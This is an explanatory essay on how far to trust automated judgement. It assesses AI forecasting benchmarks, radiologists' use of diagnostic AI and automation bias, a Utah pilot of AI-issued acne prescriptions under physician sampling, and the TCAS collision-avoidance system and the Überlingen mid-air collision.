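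A high rank among hundreds of entrants is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, partly because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots came 23rd of 539 in the Fall 2025 Cup, but was also 23rd of the 42 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition results.

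Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, and describes the method in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Ten professional forecasters answered a random sample of the bots' questions, with three days for each question, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so a bot could not earn a place through luck on the shared ones.

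The score for a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes" is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). Kelly's formula uses the same logarithmic measure. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly the score for giving 50% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 61%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 on questions from May to August 2026, which corresponds to the bots giving 70% and the professionals 70.2%.

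The result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but one team may still have been better than the other. The two teams shared 99 questions in spring, and the plausible range for the bots' average ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With results that variable, it would take about 1,300 questions for a true one-point gap to be two standard errors from zero.

The tie also holds only for the best bots as a team. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot in the summer, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding more programs to an average doesn't help if they are weaker or make the same mistakes. Someone who uses a randomly chosen forecasting program can't assume it is as good as the ten that Metaculus selected.

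Some developers point to gains in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, and that another company, FutureSearch, grew its $100,000 portfolio by 6% between June and September. The first result would take about 1,500 bets at the growth rate in the Kelly example, which would be strong evidence of skill. But winning sixteen even-odds bets in a row, staking everything each time, would also do it. The chance of that is 1 in 65,536, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* notes that millions of Americans use such markets. Nobody can tell from the starting and final balances whether the developer was skilled or lucky, but it would be easy with the full list of bets.

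Good probabilities don't guarantee good bets either. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches and found that 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. The company also classes as incoherent the 24% of bets in which agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible, since a team with a 25% chance of winning is worth backing at odds of 5 even though it will probably lose. A user who lets a program place bets relies on its skill at choosing and sizing them, which a good forecasting record doesn't demonstrate.

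### What a forecast adds to the market price

Benter asked how much the model added to the odds, and the same test is useful for forecasting programs. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and usually shows forecasters a recent market price. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute acknowledges that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that comparisons with them become less reliable over time.

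Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating the price it was shown. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price scores 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6.

The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher still by copying the price. These models are simple and much weaker than Cassi's system, but a user could easily conclude from their scores with the price that they forecast well by themselves.

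Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually against the market and found that 442 were significantly worse and none was demonstrably better, after allowing for the number of tests. This test is a little harsh, because ForecastBench scores against a market price ten days newer than the one it shows. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to passing. There is a reasonable case for testing these two separately, because others had singled them out before the analysis, and both appear to beat the market when tested that way.

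Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the risk to users is real. Someone who sees a market at 36% and a program at 37% may think two sources agree when the program has mostly repeated the market. When a question has an active market, users need to know whether the program was given the price, and its answer deserves extra weight only if it has a record of improving on such prices. FutureEval is better evidence for questions without a market, because its bots could not copy the professionals.

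### Questions unlike the scored ones

The questions used to score forecasting programs are mostly about public events that will be settled within a few months, but customers often have different questions. The Straits Times reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its sector, and that FutureSearch sees a use for forecasts in deciding which medical treatments to fund. Such decisions depend on what would happen under different choices, and often on what will happen many years from now.

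Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes several areas where the programs' success may not carry over. One is conditional questions, in which the forecaster estimates the chance of one event if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there still consider the systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement.

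Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a causal question. A bad economy could make voters elect the opposition and then last into the following year. A forecaster would then be right to assign a high probability to a bad economy if the opposition wins, even though the opposition did not cause it. A minister who treated that forecast as policy advice would wrongly conclude that an opposition victory harms the economy. Researchers can't score the causal claim directly, because they see only what follows the actual election result. The institute is therefore testing programs on Freeciv, a strategy game in which it can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. It is unclear whether skill at predicting the effects of changes in the game carries over to real policy.

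According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that within the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes. AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of bad forecasting, and because advances in different AI abilities tend to come together, the repeated misses may amount to one large mistake. But the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past may work badly in a field that changes this fast. A user can't correct for this by telling the program to assume rapid progress because, according to researchers at the institute, the program then just raises its estimates on every AI-related question without working out what rapid progress would imply.

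Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check. A program that forecasts 25 years ahead today can't be scored until the 2050s, when it will probably no longer be in use. Researchers could instead train a model only on old text and test it on what happened next, but they would have to make sure the training data contained no later information.

People without special information about a public event in the next few months should usually prefer the best forecasting programs' estimates of its probability to their own. These programs may also be worth consulting on conditional or long-range questions, because they can read far more than a person can and lay out their evidence. But their scores on short-term questions are only indirect evidence of their accuracy on these, so users have more reason to check the argument before acting on the number. A company can build a more relevant record by having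 a program forecast events that affect the company's recurring decisions, such as whether a supplier will deliver late, and comparing the program's accuracy with that of staff forecasts and the simple historical rate.

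## Doctors and diagnostic algorithms

Doctors can't easily tell when a program judges better than they do, because after sending a patient home they may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. In experiments, doctors have both ignored good advice from AI and accepted bad advice. Results from hospitals and screening programmes are more encouraging, but they depend heavily on how the work is split between doctor and machine.

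### Clinicians and formulas

Meehl's 1954 book, the source of the broken-leg case, reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas on outcomes such as which patients would recover and which prisoners would reoffend. The clinicians were clearly more accurate in at most one study.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about as good as the clinicians in 65 and clearly worse in 8. Those eight studies had no obvious subject or profession in common, but in most of them the clinicians had more information than the formula. Extra information did not always help, since clinicians did relatively worse when they could draw on an interview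 with the patient. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced clinicians.

One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer to the same facts every time, while a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. But many of the formulas relied on facts that a person had observed and written down, so the studies mainly showed that people are poor at combining facts. They provided much less evidence about whether people or machines are better at noticing them. Programs that read medical images both detect the relevant facts and combine them. These programs are also opaque, whereas a clinician could have worked through most of the old formulas with pencil and paper.

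### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition. It had no access to the patients' histories. Before they began, the radiologists read about the AI's past performance and looked at its output for 50 example patients.

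Most participants saw each patient only once. Another 68 read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its prediction changed each doctor's opinion of the same patient.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with those specialists. If the AI correctly detected something that all five had missed, the finding counted as an error.

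By this standard, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The best possible combination of the AI's and the radiologists' predictions would have scored 0.88.

On average, the radiologists achieved none of this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but brought their answers no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, so doctors have useful information that the AI lacks.

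The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. Those who had been unsure also did better with the AI, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same experiment with a broader measure and found a small benefit. Agarwal and colleagues had focused on two broad conditions, while Martin counted 15 findings and scored each as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it, which is about one fewer error in every twenty. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to gain more, although this result weakened in several alternative analyses. On both measures,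 the radiologists missed most of the improvement that the AI made possible.

### Why more information made some readings worse

An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with extra information, because they can always ignore it. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they changed their minds. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale:

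log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (the doctor's own log-odds).

An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as "evidence from the AI" only what the AI adds to what the doctor already knows. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a separate 2026 experiment, also finds that people underweight advice from AI.

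The model fitted best when it assumed that the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight and also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This second mistake, known as *correlation neglect*, could help explain why some readings got worse. Giving good advice too little weight cannot explain this by itself, because a doctor who moves only a quarter of the way in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

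A small example shows the harm it can do. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at the evidence, and three independent clues then bear on it:

- A cloudy patch on the X-ray, which both the doctor and the AI can see, multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4.
- The clinical notes, which only the doctor reads, mention no cough or fever. This divides the odds by 3.
- A faint texture that only the AI detects also divides the odds by 3.

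The doctor and the AI each arrive at odds of 4/3, or a 57% chance of pneumonia. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion multiplies the two odds and gets 16/9, or 64%. But this counts the cloudy patch twice. With the patch counted once, the three clues together give 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, or 31%.

The AI's answer should have made the doctor less worried. The patch alone suggests an 80% chance, so the AI's 57% implies that other evidence lowered its estimate. To work this out, the doctor has to know that the AI took the patch into account and roughly how much weight it gave it, which an opaque model doesn't reveal.

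Agarwal and colleagues estimate that double-counting would push the doctor in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments. Seeing the AI's prediction moved those assessments 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, double-counting would push the doctor in the right direction without going too far, and the AI's prediction moved the assessments 0.095 closer to the verdict. In the remaining 52.4%, the doctor could overshoot, and the assessments moved 0.032 further away. Weighted by how common they were, the three effects nearly cancel out.

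### How much overlap matters

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a study from MIT and Northwestern University, worked out how much weight each opinion should get when a person knows only how much the evidence overlaps on average. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two are equally skilled and the starting odds are even, then

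combined log-odds = (person's log-odds + AI's log-odds) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a doctor and an AI each put the chance of illness at 80%. The combined probability should be 94% if their evidence does not overlap, 86% if half of it does, and still 80% if they have seen exactly the same things. A doctor who ignores the overlap will say 94% in every case. Illness is likely at any of these figures, but when the evidence does overlap, the overestimate could lead the doctor to order a risky treatment that is only worthwhile above 90%.

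A weak AI can also make a better doctor less accurate. Suppose a doctor is right 76% of the time, an AI is right 67% of the time, and the doctor already knows nine tenths of the AI's evidence. By Kong and colleagues' formulas, a doctor who adds the two opinions at full weight will be right only about 75% of the time. In their model, double-counting could never lower this doctor's accuracy by much more than a percentage point. Giving the AI too little weight would reduce the loss further, so the radiologists' two mistakes, double-counting shared evidence and underweighting the AI, partly offset each other. Persuading them to trust the AI more without explaining the overlap could let a weak AI do more damage.

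Kong and colleagues tested their model on existing data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered questions about mathematics, physics and moral dilemmas before and after seeing an AI's answer. The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI's help. Those who worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 85.1%, but the AI alone would have scored 88.4%. With Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, the workers' assisted score did not clearly differ from the AI's own.

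The workers gave the AI about 28% of the ideal weight, close to the radiologists' 26%. The evidence on double-counting was different, since it ruled out complete neglect of overlap but could not show how far the workers allowed for it. There was also little to double-count, since about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, notes that assuming independence does no harm when there is no overlap. The radiologists are a better test of double-counting because they and the AI used the same image.

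Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reports that adjusting people's trust in the AI raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points. The gain was simulated and applies only to GPT-4o. When a worker and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer a statistical rule rated more likely. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while the workers chose it in 70%. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes.

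### Giving each case to one reader

If doctors combine their judgement with an AI's so poorly, a hospital could let one or the other decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this for airspace opacity (hazy areas in the lungs). The AI reads every X-ray first. Depending on the probability of opacity it predicts, either the AI decides alone or a radiologist decides, with or without seeing the AI's prediction.

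How to divide X-rays between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a case. A radiologist's reading cost about $10, so if a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should read more of the X-rays, but never more than about 51%, and they should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate version of this policy would make fewer serious mistakes and save about $4.90 per case.

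These calculations treat one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. They also assume that radiologists would read X-rays as they did before, but doctors who know that the AI has left a case to them might guess that it is difficult. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would take over more of the cases.

Training doctors might be an alternative, because a doctor who combined the evidence correctly would do better with the AI's prediction than without it. Developers could also change the AI. Alex Moehring, one of the experiment's designers, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly less accurate AI could help doctors more if it used information they did not already have.

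### Planted mistakes in mammograms

Radiologists can also follow an AI into obvious error. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for all ten mammograms in a practice set, but wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed. The last column here combines the other two in the proportions of the main set, 28 right suggestions to 12 wrong ones:

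| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they usually accepted a wrong suggestion or chose another wrong answer, and they also missed about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

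The readers' trust was reasonable. A system that is right 70% of the time would get ten practice cases in a row right only about 3% of the time, so they had good reason to think this one was much better. As *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, the AI was simulated, so the results cannot show how often doctors make such mistakes with a real product.

The experiment also had no readings without AI, so readers may have got some of the 12 mammograms wrong simply because they were difficult. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without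 these false alarms, but only 7 times with them. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the most experienced. The numbers are small, but they suggest that false alarms change readers' opinions and that experience protects against this.

These results and those of the chest X-ray experiment can both be true. Radiologists in that experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but a doctor who usually underweights advice can still accept a wrong suggestion when their own opinion is weak. The form of the advice probably matters too. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw a probability, which they could take partly into account, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw a category on a scale with several neighbouring ones, and could easily settle on the one they were shown.

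In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch proposes that such systems show their confidence, explain their reasoning and leave doctors feeling accountable for the decision. Showing confidence is unlikely to be enough, because CheXpert showed radiologists its probabilities and the radiologists still went wrong, mostly when those probabilities indicated uncertainty.

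### What happened in hospitals and screening programmes

Doctors who use the same system for years can learn how it behaves, but few experiments give them that chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged embolisms, while others accepted almost all.

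The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. We cannot tell which from the rejection rate alone. Each radiologist's monthly number of scans also nearly doubled, which would leave less time to question the AI. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about large harms. But most of the scans probably did not bear on a patient's survival, so a moderate change in accuracy might not have noticeably affected mortality.

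Randomised trials provide stronger evidence, and the largest in breast screening is MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas in the examinations with higher scores.

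Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that using AI in breast cancer screening reduced the number of mammogram readings by radiologists by 44%. Screening with the AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore how many women were diagnosed with cancer between a clear screening result and their next scheduled appointment. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that this happened to 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that screening with the AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that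 screening caught, was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it.

Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. This implies that many of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced later or not at all. Longer follow-up could show how many there were of each kind, and whether the women screened with the AI lived longer.

MASAI tested the marks on the images and the second reading of the riskiest cases together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit. Its design does avoid one weakness of the laboratory experiments, because part of the AI's contribution did not depend on anyone weighing its advice correctly. The AI's score determined which cases a second radiologist read.

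### Do doctors lose their skills?

An AI that improves diagnoses could still leave doctors worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without the AI. In those, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, was 22.4%, down from 28.4% in the three months before the clinics introduced the AI.

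The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months probably didn't erase much of their skill. A change of habit is more plausible. A doctor who expects the AI to highlight growths may search less actively, and may keep doing so on days without it.

The comparison has a serious weakness because other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may have differed too, although the researchers adjusted for some of their characteristics. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Such tools usually increase detection, so something besides lost skill may have lowered the rate for everyone. However, the rate with AI could also have been low because doctors searched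 less actively and missed growths that the AI failed to highlight.

The study did not include clinics that never adopted the AI, so detection may have been falling anyway. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI for several months and then have all of them work without it. It should include trainees as well as experienced doctors, because trainees who use the AI might never learn to detect as well on their own.

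### Loosening the checks in Utah

In all these studies a doctor remained responsible for each patient. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 gradually ends that arrangement. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported that month that an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample.

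The physician acts as a check only for the first 100 patients. After that, a patient may already be using the wrong acne cream when someone notices the mistake. Acne treatment is a sensible place to try this, since a poor choice of cream usually does limited harm and is easy to reverse.

We can compare the thresholds with what a clean record would show. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing in the first 500, so rare harms, such as treating a dangerous skin condition as acne, could easily go unseen.

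All this assumes that the reviewing physicians notice the mistakes. Like the readers in the mammography experiment, they may be inclined to accept an answer they have already seen, and the AI would then be given more autonomy because of a record that overstates its accuracy. Physicians could guard against this by choosing a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice. The weekly sample also needs to be large enough to include rare mistakes. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 20 a week, the sample will contain no mistakes in about four weeks out of five.

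## Aircraft and trading systems with little or no human check

Airline pilots have to follow the advice of TCAS, a collision warning system, even when a human controller tells them to do the opposite. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew went against its advice. MCAS, part of the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, and an order-routing program at the American broker Knight Capital both did great damage by acting on their own. People were watching both systems, but they had too little time to work out what the software was doing, and nothing limited the harm it could do in the meantime.

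### How two aircraft steer apart

TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft for their altitude and estimates when each aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, pilots hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger persists at about 35 seconds, they get a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

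*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses the advisory. TCAS projects both flight paths forward in straight lines, then works out what would happen if its own aircraft climbed or descended, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps the gap large enough.

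If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must not pick the same direction. Every transponder has a permanent address, and the unit on the aircraft with the lower address selects first. It then sends the other unit a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the second unit selects from the manoeuvres that remain.

Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, 35 seconds from meeting, and TCAS advises one to climb and the other to descend. Each pilot reacts after five seconds and takes about three more to reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If both obey, they pass about 1,420 feet apart. If one obeys and the other stays level, the gap is about 710 feet. If one obeys and the other does the opposite of the advice, both go the same way and the gap is zero.

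Doing the opposite of an advisory is therefore worse than doing nothing. In the simple override calculation, a person's choice affected only whether their own answer was right. But a pilot who reverses an advisory makes it dangerous for the other pilot to follow theirs, and the other pilot has no way of knowing this. Even a pilot with excellent judgement should not reverse an advisory, because each advisory is safe only in combination with the other.

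Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews respond. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic grew eightfold while the rate of collisions involving airliners fell almost a hundredfold, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Better radar and air traffic control also contributed to that fall.

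### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots approached each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed what happened from the cockpit recordings, flight data and radar in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

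A single controller in Zurich was handling the entire airspace while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens because a delayed Airbus needed help to land. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, and he did not know that this switched off the visual collision warning. They had also disconnected the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to call him but could not get through.

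The last minute went as follows:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The crew starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
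| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's copilot noticed the conflict at once and pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, but after the controller's second instruction he pushed it forward again. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

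The Tupolev's crew had to choose between conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, either of which alone would have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first TCAS advisories. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing's crew to descend.

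The captain had reasons to trust the controller. The Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere told pilots to follow TCAS advisories. The BFU found these rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed them among the causes of the accident.

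But the controller knew less than the captain supposed. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second, and his screen didn't show that either crew had received an advisory. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. Only the two TCAS units had exchanged the decisive fact, so this was not the broken-leg case it appeared to be.

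TCAS could have reversed its advice when the Tupolev went the wrong way. But the version on board would reverse it only if, among other conditions, the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, because frequent reversals would have made pilots distrust the system. Both aircraft were descending together, so they never reached that separation. Engineers had developed a modification that would have reversed the advice in this situation, but neither aircraft had it.

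### Pilots' compliance with TCAS

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says before, during or after the advisory. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Current guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, is that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must tell the controller immediately.

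Many still don't follow it properly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for Eurocontrol, examined a year of radar data from Europe's busiest airspace. They compared each aircraft's rate of climb or descent with the one TCAS had asked for:

| Advisories | Followed | Too weak | Opposite direction | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, after 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
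| All types, after 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| "Climb" and "descend" only, after 12 seconds | 26% | 58% | 11% | 6% |

The first row makes pilots look worse than they are. They have five seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs about three more to reach the required rate, so a pilot who responds correctly may still be slightly below that rate after eight seconds. Most of the advisories told pilots to level off, and an aircraft that is slow to stop climbing may count as flying the opposite way. The last row is more worrying, because it covers the kind of advisory issued at Überlingen and allows more time. Most of those pilots moved in the right direction, but too gently.

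Even under a more lenient method that allowed for reaction time, about half of the pilots told to climb or descend didn't reach the required rate, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol acknowledged that the study was poorly suited to showing directly whether this made flying less safe, although aircraft whose pilots complied passed each other at a greater vertical distance.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why pilots fail to comply. A common explanation is that pilots can see the other aircraft and judge that it is no threat, but they also disobeyed at high altitude, where they are less likely to see it in time. Another possible reason, according to Katz and colleagues, is that TCAS produces many needless alerts in crowded airspace. In a typical case, an aircraft is climbing fast towards an assigned level just below another aircraft, and the alert seems pointless because the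 pilot already intends to level off.

Pilots learn little from experience about when TCAS is right. The study recorded 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, about one per 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. In 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so most pilots who disobeyed were not going against a manoeuvre coordinated with another aircraft. A pilot who ignores an advisory will nearly always land safely, and may wrongly conclude that ignoring it was sensible.

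Manufacturers have responded by giving the pilot less to do. One Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. Another links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director, which helps crews fly the manoeuvre correctly.

### ACAS X and its table

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, and a small change to one rule can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces these rules with a table of numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, after it had a lower risk of collision and gave fewer alerts than TCAS in simulations.

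The version for large aircraft describes each situation with five quantities: the difference in height between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. For every combination of these quantities, the table contains a value for each possible advisory. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 advisories, plus the option of issuing none.

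A computer calculates these values in advance by *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of giving advisory a in situation s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is negative because it consists of penalties. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the value of the best advisory in s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. The probabilities allow for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who react late.

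The designers set a large penalty for a collision and small ones for giving an advisory or changing it. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If climbing cuts the chance of a collision from 1% to 0.1%, the average penalty is 100 points without an advisory and 20 with an advisory to climb, so the system issues the advisory. If climbing cuts the chance only from 0.05% to 0.01%, the average penalty is 5 points without the advisory and 11 with it, so the system doesn't issue it.

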